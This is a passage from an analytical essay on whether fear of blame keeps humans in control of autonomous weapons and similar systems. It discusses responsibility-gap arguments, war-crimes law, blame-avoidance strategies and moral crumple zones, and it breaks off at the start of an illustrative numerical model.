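# Does accountability pressure keep humans in control of autonomous systems?

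## The claim and the terms it uses

Accountability pressure is the incentive to keep a person involved in a decision because someone may have to answer for it in court, to voters, or to professional superiors and peers. It can arise wherever machines could act alone and do serious harm, such as in weapons, cars, hospitals and public offices. It can now also arise with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts or equipment. Many people expect this pressure to keep humans in charge of such decisions, especially decisions to kill.

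Military targeting is the clearest example. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, puts the reader in the place of a commander at 2:47 am. Software supplied by an allied force recommends a strike, with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts in the ally's intelligence cell, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours working out the target's habits. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer on the radio has thirty seconds to give advice. The commander authorises the strike, and in the article it goes well.

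### Who answers, and to whom

Suppose the strike had killed a family instead. Bovens's definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) helps to sort out what would happen next. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever judges the actor, such as a court, a parliament, a journalist or a boss. The actor need not actually face consequences, but they must be possible, or the actor is only providing information.

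The commander faces several forums. Under legal accountability, the commander answers to courts, which apply written standards. A prosecutor would ask whether the commander broke the laws of war personally or is liable through command responsibility. Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Under political accountability, officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, with the press as an unofficial forum. A defence minister can lose office over a strike even if the strike was lawful.

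In Bovens's scheme, professional accountability means answering to peers. A medical tribunal, for example, judges a surgeon's error by the standards of surgeons. Soldiers have something close to this in the chain of command. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he authorised his men to fire on what turned out to be the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded in the episode. He immediately told his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

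Many people contribute to a software-proposed strike besides the person who authorised it. Analysts built the target file, engineers trained the model, a procurement office bought it, a lawyer advised and a minister sent the force. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes several ways in which forums get around it. A court can treat the organisation as a single body, a parliament can hold the person in charge responsible, and a disciplinary tribunal can try to weigh each individual's contribution. The choice determines who has something to fear. If the defence department pays compensation and nobody's career suffers, an official choosing between an approval step and full automation has little personal reason to prefer the approval step. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, in which nobody can fairly or legally answer for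 a harm.

The claim about human control concerns what people do before any harm occurs, whereas punishment comes afterwards. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, but he also observes that actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust their conduct to avoid it. Fear of punishment can restrain officials for decades without a single trial. A court martial can also end an officer's career without having influenced any earlier decision, if the officer never expected it or somebody else chose the weapon. Rare punishment is therefore weak evidence that nobody fears it, though if errors go unpunished for long enough, people should eventually learn that they need not fear it.

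### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's part in an automated decision by their position relative to a "loop", which in targeting is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. A human is in the loop if the system needs a person's approval for each action, on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody has any part in the action after activation.

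The same weapon can fall under more than one heading. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which would put a human in the loop. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, operates with the human out of the loop. It is arguably an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The software in the Australian example is a decision-support system, since it proposes a target and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS,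 questions that distinction, arguing that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system.

The labels also depend on which task the loop covers. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give the example of an elevator, which has no human in the loop if the task is moving the car up and down, because elevator operators are gone, but has every passenger in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, warns that many people who use the phrase "human in the loop" never say which loop they mean. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks argues for dropping the phrase for autonomous weapons because it suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. The article holds that the accountable human act is authorising force before the weapon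 is deployed.

Being in the loop does not guarantee influence either. Crootof and colleagues count a person who merely rubber-stamps the machine's output as a human in the loop, because the law often puts people in that position. Two further terms distinguish having influence from merely being in the loop.

Meaningful human control is control by a person who has the time, information and power to change the outcome. A doctor has it if she reads a program's suggested diagnosis, examines the patient and can order a different treatment. Nominal approval is a sign-off given without that time, information or power. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), describes operators who approve machine-generated targets within seconds, which he says is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". European data-protection guidance, quoted by Crootof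 and colleagues, similarly requires oversight of civilian decisions to come from someone with the authority and competence to change them, and does not accept a "token gesture".

The Australian commander falls somewhere in between. He or she can refuse, according to the article on The Cove, but has only ninety seconds to check sixteen hours of other people's analysis. Witnesses before the US Congress raised the same worry in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Months earlier, a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had raised doubts about the Pentagon's AI targeting (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

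Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine misses even when other evidence shows it. Imagine that a second camera feed shows children in the courtyard of the recommended building, and that the commander glances at the 0.94 and approves anyway. More time might not have helped, because automation bias can affect even a person who has an hour and full authority. Lack of time is a separate problem, since even a thoroughly sceptical officer with five seconds may be able to give only nominal approval. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) lists automation bias, bad incentives and opaque systems among the things that undermine oversight even where it satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule on paper.

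### The claim as a chain of causes

The best-known version of the idea is the slogan that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. It appeared on a page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training course. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reports that someone found the page among their father's work documents, that a flood later destroyed it, and that IBM's archives could not locate it. In 2024 IBM wrote, more mildly, that keeping a human in the loop helps to ensure that an actual person is accountable for what an AI system does (quoted in *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli, 2026).

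The slogan is about what organisations ought to do. That accountability pressure *will* keep humans in control is a prediction about what they do in fact, and a prediction needs a mechanism. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. People expect the system to do serious harm sometimes.
2. They expect courts, voters or superiors to look for someone to blame when it does.
3. The people who decide how much the system may do alone foresee that blame, and foresee that it could reach them.
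4. They therefore keep a person in the decision.

Each step in the claim should leave evidence. If officials expect harm, their legal reviews, test reports and plans will discuss it. If blame follows harm, past errors will have led to inquiries, dismissals, lost elections or convictions, and the public will tell pollsters that someone should be punished. If officials foresee that blame, those with more to lose should be warier of full automation, so an officer whose name goes on the strike order should be warier than a colleague protected by secrecy or immunity. If fear of blame determines the design, designers will keep human approval in systems that could work without it, even where it adds expense or delay, and will remove it when someone moves the liability elsewhere.

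The third step holds only if decision-makers expect more blame without a human in the decision than with one. A general who thinks the public will punish him for letting a machine kill on its own has a reason to keep an officer who approves the decision. If he thinks he can blame the machine instead, he has a reason to remove the officer, possibly out of the same fear of blame.

### Three outcomes

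The claim that accountability keeps humans in control may mean any of three things. The first is that accountability slows the removal of humans, so full automation comes later than the technology would allow. The second is that it preserves a formal role, in which a rule or procedure still requires a person's approval. The third is that it preserves real control, so the person can still change the result.

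An air force might hold back a fully autonomous drone for five years, then field it with an approval button, but assign each operator so many drones that nobody can spend more than a few seconds on any one decision. Accountability pressure would have delayed deployment and given operators a formal role, but little control. Humans can also keep some control without a formal role in each decision. On warships with the Aegis air-defence system, as the Lieber Institute piece describes, the commander does not approve every interception, but selects in advance, at human speed, how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat.

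The three outcomes also need different evidence. To show a delay, we need an estimate of when the technology was ready. The text of a regulation can show that a person has a formal role. To show that the person has control, we need to know how long they had to decide, what was on the screen, and whether anyone ever refused.

### Other reasons for a human's presence

Accountability is one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues say a human in the loop might serve. Others include catching errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons to the people affected and slowing things down. The rival explanations for a human's presence that matter most here are unreliable technology, habit, law and cost.

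Humans may stay in control because the technology is not good enough. Ramos wants humans to keep making the lethal decision in close ground combat because he thinks machines compute but do not judge. A child crouched by a roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he does not believe that more data will let a machine tell which. Although he tells a story of owning up to a mistake, his argument does not depend on having someone to blame. Just Security also finds that the Pentagon's restraint often comes from technical limits, including hacking and unintended engagements.

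Habit and professional self-interest are a second possibility. Crootof and colleagues observe that fighter pilots push back hard against the idea that drones can replace them, and doctors and lawyers defend their roles similarly. Professionals tend to present this resistance as concern about errors, so outsiders have trouble telling the motives apart.

Law can require a human for reasons unrelated to automation. Two road traffic treaties, from 1949 and 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, and the 1949 treaty was written before blame for self-driving cars was a concern. Law can also give developers a reason to keep a human involved. In the United States, software that only supports a health professional's decision can avoid the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical devices, and Duke University's developers worked with regulators to make sure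 their sepsis-alert system qualified for this exemption. However, law is hard to separate from accountability pressure as an explanation, because legislators sometimes require a human precisely so that someone will be answerable. In those cases, accountability pressure works through the law.

Finally, automation is not always cheaper. An organisation may spend less by keeping a clerk who types things into a system than by building an interface that ordinary people can use.

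Any of these motives, or several at once, could put an officer at the console, so the officer's presence is little evidence of why he or she is there. Who takes the blame afterwards doesn't help either, because people tend to blame whoever was nearest. For example, only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a doctor has to sign for any drug that a program recommends. If the doctor follows a program's wrong diagnosis, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law here remains unsettled. But the prescribing rule already required a doctor, regardless of who would be liable.

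Liability sometimes puts a person in the system without giving them any power. Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as the law assigns responsibility to the human involved in the moment, designers have an incentive to include one, even if that person has no effective way to affect the decision. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. In such a case, every step of the causal chain would hold, but the person would have only a formal role.

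The explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change. If humans stay in place because the technology is unreliable, they should leave when the machine outperforms them. If they stay because a statute requires it, they should leave when it is repealed, and if they stay because of cost, they should leave when the software becomes cheaper than their salaries. If the reason is habit, new organisations should automate first, because they have no pilots or clerks to defend their jobs. If the reason is accountability pressure, a person should stay even after the machine has become more accurate, cheaper and legal to run alone, for as long as somebody with a say in the decision would otherwise have to answer for the machine's mistakes.

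## Arguments that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame

The threat of blame can keep a person involved in a decision only if there is someone to blame. The philosophers and lawyers who see an accountability gap argue that when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, every person who might be held responsible has a good excuse, and the machine cannot be held responsible.

### Machines that learn

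The philosopher Andreas Matthias first described the problem, for machines in general, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. This makes blame easy to assign with ordinary machines. We blame the user if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer if the candle explodes. The operating manual, written or merely understood, marks where the manufacturer's control ends and the user's begins.

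A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the bad choice came from experience the rover gathered on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error, so their designers have to allow mistakes for the machines to improve.

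Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. He doesn't expect supervisors to close this gap, because people build these machines for jobs in which the machine knows more or acts faster than a supervisor. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He adds that the machines would be unnecessary if every one of them could have an expert beside it.

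I think the weak point here is what counts as prediction.

The rover's programmers could not have foreseen that particular hole, but they could have foreseen that a learning rover would sometimes misjudge the ground. Matthias answers in a footnote that a statistical expectation is no guarantee against errors, and so does not settle who is responsible. Yet people often blame each other for taking statistical risks. They blame a driver who overtakes on blind bends, even though he cannot predict which car he will hit. Likewise, an army that fields a weapon knowing that it misidentifies one vehicle in fifty has accepted that risk for everyone on the road. Matthias gives a good reason not to blame anyone for the particular error, but a much weaker reason not to blame whoever accepted the error rate.

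### Sparrow's case against using such weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument about who should face it instead runs as follows:

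1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds the practical point that nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

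Programmers have two excuses. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. An autonomous weapon can also, by definition, make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies usually prefer to blame the commander, as they would for a stray artillery shell. Sparrow agrees about existing weapons, which he thinks are similar enough to artillery. But he argues that if a future weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders will influence its actions without determining them, so punishing the commander would mean punishing someone for another agent's choice.

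Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would require making it suffer, in a way that could move us to pity if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever suffer like this. If they did, they would be moral persons, so using them in place of soldiers would still send persons to die.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be blamed themselves. An army can still name the commanding officer as responsible, but Sparrow thinks this is unfair to the officer, and that it is also unfair to the people killed if nobody is held responsible.

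The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a way to assign blame. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat. The judges did not have to decide who was to blame for each thing the children did, because using them was itself the crime. Legislators could likewise make it a crime to field an unreliable autonomous weapon.

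Other replies challenge the third premise. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who decides whether and where to launch it can be responsible for the result without having picked the target. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what these weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept the blame in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Consent would make the arrangement fairer to that person but would not give them any control over the weapon, and the victims' relatives may not want someone who merely volunteered to be blamed.

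The law professor Kevin Jon Heller objects to Sparrow's picture of the machine, arguing in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that these weapons do not decide anything. In his view, they carry out targeting rules that humans gave them, so a human has decided to kill. This is persuasive for a drone programmed to attack a particular type of radar. It is less persuasive for a weapon whose targeting rules come from training that nobody fully understands, because the humans involved may have caused the killing without being able to foresee it, which was Matthias's point.

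Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, but for a different reason. He treats responsibility as partly forward-looking, so people can respond to a harmful machine by correcting it and preventing a repeat. An air force that grounds a faulty drone and retrains its software has done something useful, but that may not be enough for the families of the people the drone killed.

### Four gaps, and the wish to punish

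Some of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" means several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four of them in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Their examples are mostly civilian, such as a doctor who cannot explain a computer-assisted diagnosis to her patient, but each gap has a military equivalent.

| Gap | What is missing | Military example |
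|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame because of what he or she intended, knew or controlled | A drone adapts to a new region and begins to mistake buses for troop carriers, which nobody could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | An officer cannot tell a survivor why the software marked her house as a target |
| Public accountability | Officials' explanations to a public forum | A ministry refers a parliamentary committee to a contractor, which will not disclose how its model works |
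| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to carry it out | Engineers improve the detection of tanks, and nobody thinks to test the software on school buses |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. But ministers answer to parliament whether or not anyone is culpable, so a culpability gap does not mean that officials have nothing to fear. A court can also convict an operator without the ministry ever explaining why it bought the weapon. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large bureaucracies left culpability gaps long before machines could learn, and that people have less reason to be careful when they can escape blame more easily.

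John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a serious harm, but the robot is not a fit target and no human is guilty enough. One danger is that they will pick a scapegoat. Devitt (2022) expects society to punish the operators of military AI while the people who create and maintain it face little accountability, which would make the operators moral crumple zones. A culpability gap may therefore not protect operators from punishment.

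### A drone, a minibus and the law of war crimes

Lawyers make a version of the argument that does not depend on whether machines have free will. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published jointly with a clinic at Harvard Law School, argues that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths caused by fully autonomous weapons. According to a Harvard Law School summary, the report's concern is that this would mean "no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims".

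Suppose a lieutenant sends an autonomous drone to patrol a road and destroy enemy armoured vehicles, and the drone destroys a minibus carrying a family. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove what was in her mind. If she wanted the drone to kill civilians, or knew that it was virtually certain to, she is guilty, just as she would be if she had used a rifle. Heller notes that nearly all critics of autonomous weapons accept this.

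The case is harder if the lieutenant was reckless, for example if she knew that the drone sometimes confuses minibuses with armoured vehicles and launched it anyway. Customary international law sometimes allows a conviction for consciously taking such a risk, but the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent or knowledge unless the prosecutor relies on command responsibility. If the danger never occurred to her, she has not committed a war crime, however careless she was.

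The prosecutor might then turn to the lieutenant's colonel. Command responsibility requires that the colonel had effective control over his subordinates, that they committed a crime, and that he knew about it and failed to act. The drone cannot be the subordinate, because it cannot commit a crime and he cannot punish it. The lieutenant is his subordinate, but if she made an honest mistake, she committed no crime, so he is not liable as her commander.

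Even if she did commit an offence, the prosecutor must prove what the colonel knew. Suppose he had read a test report that the drone occasionally misidentifies vehicles. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the *Blaškić* appeal at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, where the judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility. A commander needed information that put him on notice of offences, and knowing of just any risk was not enough. The Rome Statute sets a lower bar for military commanders, who can be liable for what they "should have known". But a drone that acts within seconds may give the colonel no warning before the harm is done.

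Heller replies that the same problems arise when humans do the shooting. If a soldier destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank, he has committed no war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. His commander is not liable either. To make accountability an objection to autonomous weapons in particular, critics would have to show that the machines make such unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do.

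Heller also thinks that having many people involved can help the prosecutor. Suppose that a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. Even if the officer who activated it did not know that this could happen, a programmer who did know could be guilty of aiding and abetting. A commander can also be liable for crimes by unidentified members of a unit under his control, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Orić* case. Under command responsibility, Heller finds only one gap peculiar to autonomous weapons, which arises when the guilty person is unknown and belongs to a group outside any military or civilian chain of command. He expects this to be very rare.

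I find his comparison convincing as a reply to Human Rights Watch,

 though it also undermines the expectation that the law of war crimes keeps humans in control. If an honest mistake is no crime whoever makes it, the lieutenant gains little legal protection by replacing the autonomous drone with one that needs her approval, and her superiors gain little either. Approving each strike might even expose her to more risk, since a prosecutor could ask what she saw on the screen. Heller's argument also leaves open how often the machines will err. One faulty software update could cause the same mistake in a thousand drones, whereas a soldier's mistake is usually his own.

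### Making the state pay

Rebecca Crootof, one of the three law professors who wrote *Humans in the Loop*, accepts that autonomous weapons can commit serious violations of the laws of war without any individual being guilty. In *War Torts* (2016), she proposes that the state pay instead. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. The same act can also be a crime, so a man who assaults someone can go to prison and owe damages. Under her proposal, the state would be under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, so the family of those killed in the minibus would not have to prove what the lieutenant knew.

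The law of state responsibility already supports part of this. Malik and colleagues explain that the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state, whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. It is harder to get a state to accept a claim and pay it.

War torts would close the gap in compensation, but they would not necessarily keep a human in the decision. A state that pays for every wrongful death wants fewer of them. If drones made fewer errors without human approval, strict liability would give the state a reason to remove the human. And if the payments were small compared with the military advantage, the state might treat them as a running cost.

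### A proof that accountability can become impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that no scheme can properly assign responsibility in some groups of humans and AI agents. They set four conditions for sharing out responsibility for an outcome:

1. Only agents whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
2. No agent's share is larger than the probability with which that agent could foresee the outcome when acting.
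3. At least one agent receives more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The proof applies to feedback loops in which humans and machines respond to each other. Each machine has an autonomy score from 0 to 1, which is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Call the lowest score in the loop *L*. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that, for some outcomes, no agent in the loop can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *L*. The second condition limits each agent's share to the same value, so *n* agents can bear at most *n*(1 − *L*) between them. If *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, and the fourth condition fails.

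In one example, an intelligence officer works with a program that analyses drone video and another that assigns drones to targets, and each responds to the others. With three agents, some responsibility falls to nobody once the programs' autonomy scores exceed about 0.67. If both programs score 0.8, each agent can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so 0.4 cannot be assigned to anyone. Audits and oversight boards cannot close this gap unless they also reduce the programs' autonomy.

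The final sum is correct, but the second condition is hard to accept. A man who loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger's head foresees her death with a probability of one in six. If she dies, the second condition allows him at most a sixth of the responsibility, and since nobody else was involved, the rest belongs to no one. So the conditions conflict even in a case with one human and no machines. The proof that responsibility can be fully assigned below the threshold avoids this conflict only by assuming that the agents' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1.

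The fourth condition is also less natural than it looks. Courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for an entire harm, so shares of legal liability need not add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their impossibility result no longer holds if responsibility can rest on the group as a whole, which is roughly what Crootof proposes for the state.

The theorem does not cover Sparrow's bomber either. It requires a loop that includes both humans and machines, so a weapon that sends nothing back to the officer who launched it counts as governable, however autonomous it is. Even a scheme that meets all four conditions may assign much of the responsibility to software, which leaves the victims with the problem Sparrow described. The computer experiments, on 3,000 randomly generated groups, check that the model behaves as the formulas predict, and the paper does not present them as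 evidence about real systems. The theorem is best read as a warning against dividing blame according to what each participant could foresee.

### Why a gap might not stop anyone

Even if Sparrow is right that using these weapons is wrong because nobody can answer for what they do, governments may still use them, and he did not expect them to refrain. He thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that armies would eventually drop the requirement because combat would become too fast for human reactions and enemies would attack the communication links to human operators. Once one country had weapons that worked without approval, he thought, the others would have a strong incentive to follow. He also doubted that approval would be enough, since a pilot who fires at an icon because software labelled it hostile is relying on the software to identify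 the target.

Matthias likewise thought it unrealistic to stop using machines that learn. Nearly two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap would stay open unless somebody took on the big technology companies and wealthy people who can disregard the rules. A better theory of responsibility would not solve that problem of power.

Some governments might even welcome a gap in responsibility. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, reports the concern that such a gap could encourage lawlessness, because criminal law would no longer give people a reason to use the weapons responsibly. A minister who wants to order a legally doubtful strike may prefer a weapon whose choices nobody can trace to the ministry.

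Cyberweapons that spread without further orders give some idea of how states behave when few people at home can question them. According to Malik and colleagues, officials briefed no congressional committee before deploying Stuxnet, the American-Israeli computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. No Russian legislative body reviewed NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017. Secrecy explains these decisions at least as well as a wish to blame the machine does, and neither weapon selected people to kill.

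## When blame would keep a person in the decision, and when it would not

How much a ministry or company chooses to automate depends on whom its decision-makers expect to be blamed when a machine kills someone, and on what they can do beforehand to shift that blame. Arguments about who ought to answer for the killing don't settle this, because the blame officials expect or receive may not match what they deserve.

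### How officials avoid blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2010) that the wish to avoid blame shapes how governments present themselves, organise themselves and carry out routine work. Officials have reason to be defensive, because people pay more attention to bad news than to good. A drone that hits a wedding, for example, gets far more news coverage than one that identifies a thousand targets correctly.

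Brendan Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game* describes Hood's three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame. A defence minister who wants drones that pick their own targets could use any of them. A presentational strategy changes what people believe, so the minister might tell reporters that the software only gives advice. An agency strategy changes who is formally responsible, so the minister might issue an order making a lieutenant answerable for each strike. A policy strategy changes what the organisation does or how it does it, so the minister might impose a strict protocol or decide not to buy the drones, which would delay automation. Making the lieutenant answerable gives a person a formal role, but it shields the minister whether or not the lieutenant can judge the target.

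Mitchell (2021), in *Principals, agents and passing the buck*, argues that leaders delegate to manage blame as well as to get work done more efficiently, and that the usual account is incomplete because it considers only efficiency. If he is right, an official choosing between a soldier and a machine will compare how well each would take the blame as well as how well each would decide. Delegating does not always protect the leader, though. Mitchell's opening example is Dominic Raab, Britain's foreign secretary during the fall of Kabul in 2021, who returned from a holiday in Crete to calls for his resignation.

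Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance and model them as two consecutive decisions. Putting an operator in a system would be anticipatory, and blaming her after an accident would be reactive. The first decision makes the second possible because it provides an operator to blame.

Reactive blame avoidance is easier to study because it happens in public. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues examined two failures of school-leaving exams, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. They tested whether officeholders responded in the stages the theory predicts, and estimated how each response affected the level of blame the next day. The results did not fit the hypothesis precisely but were consistent with the general idea of blame avoidance. This support is modest, and it concerns how officials responded once the press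 was criticizing them, not how they had designed the exam system.

Motives are also hard to prove. Boerbaitz objects that an agency head who delegates to specialists may be avoiding blame or may want their expertise, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Hood replies that the motive doesn't always matter, because an advisory board that a director sets up for protection from blame can still make the agency work better. By the same reasoning, a minister might require human approval purely out of self-interest, and the officer whose approval is required might still stop a bad strike, provided she has the time, information and power.

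### The operator who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish describes what happens when the operator lacks those things. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish based the idea mainly on two accidents.

On 28 March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not help, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they judged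 the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The operators had made mistakes, but managers had also told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners, and had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe.

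Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the control stick what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

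Elish traces this pattern partly to the rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over in an emergency, and their skills fade when a machine usually does the flying. But if the handover goes wrong, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

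Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so they delivered more. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a computer mistake, and numerous lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could tell that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. An air strike that kills a family while an officer watches the screen would be likely to create one.

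Elish chose these cases to illustrate a concept, and they concern press coverage more than court judgments. She accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so some of the blame was fair. Blaming the operators also did not protect the nuclear industry for long, since the accident profoundly changed its course.

The cases also don't show that anyone installed an operator to absorb blame. Tesla came closer to that in 2015, when it proposed that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. Google's engineers instead decided that they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing difficult moments to a driver, and shifted their focus away from cars that depended on such handoffs. So a company that understands the crumple zone may remove the person instead of giving them more control. Uber perhaps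 did not understand it before its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

A person can also lose control even if the rules don't change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the literature on drone swarms in disaster response and describes how oversight requirements turn into prompts on a dashboard. Operators may remain formally responsible but lose the practical means to interrupt the swarm.

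### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows why an official might prefer approval without control. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates an argument and measures nothing. Suppose that an official is deciding how a weapon will choose its targets, and calculates the blame he can expect as follows:

expected blame = chance of error × harm × share of the blame that reaches him

The official subtracts the blame he expects from what he gains in speed and picks the option with the highest result. Every error does harm of 100. A person in full control errs 5% of the time, and the machine 4%. The official's share of the blame is 0.3 when an operator absorbs most of it and 0.9 when there is no operator. Full autonomy brings a gain of *G*. Nominal approval brings *G* − 1, because even a quick signature takes time and someone has to be paid to give it.

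| Option | Expected blame | Gain | Result at *G* = 2 | Result at *G* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
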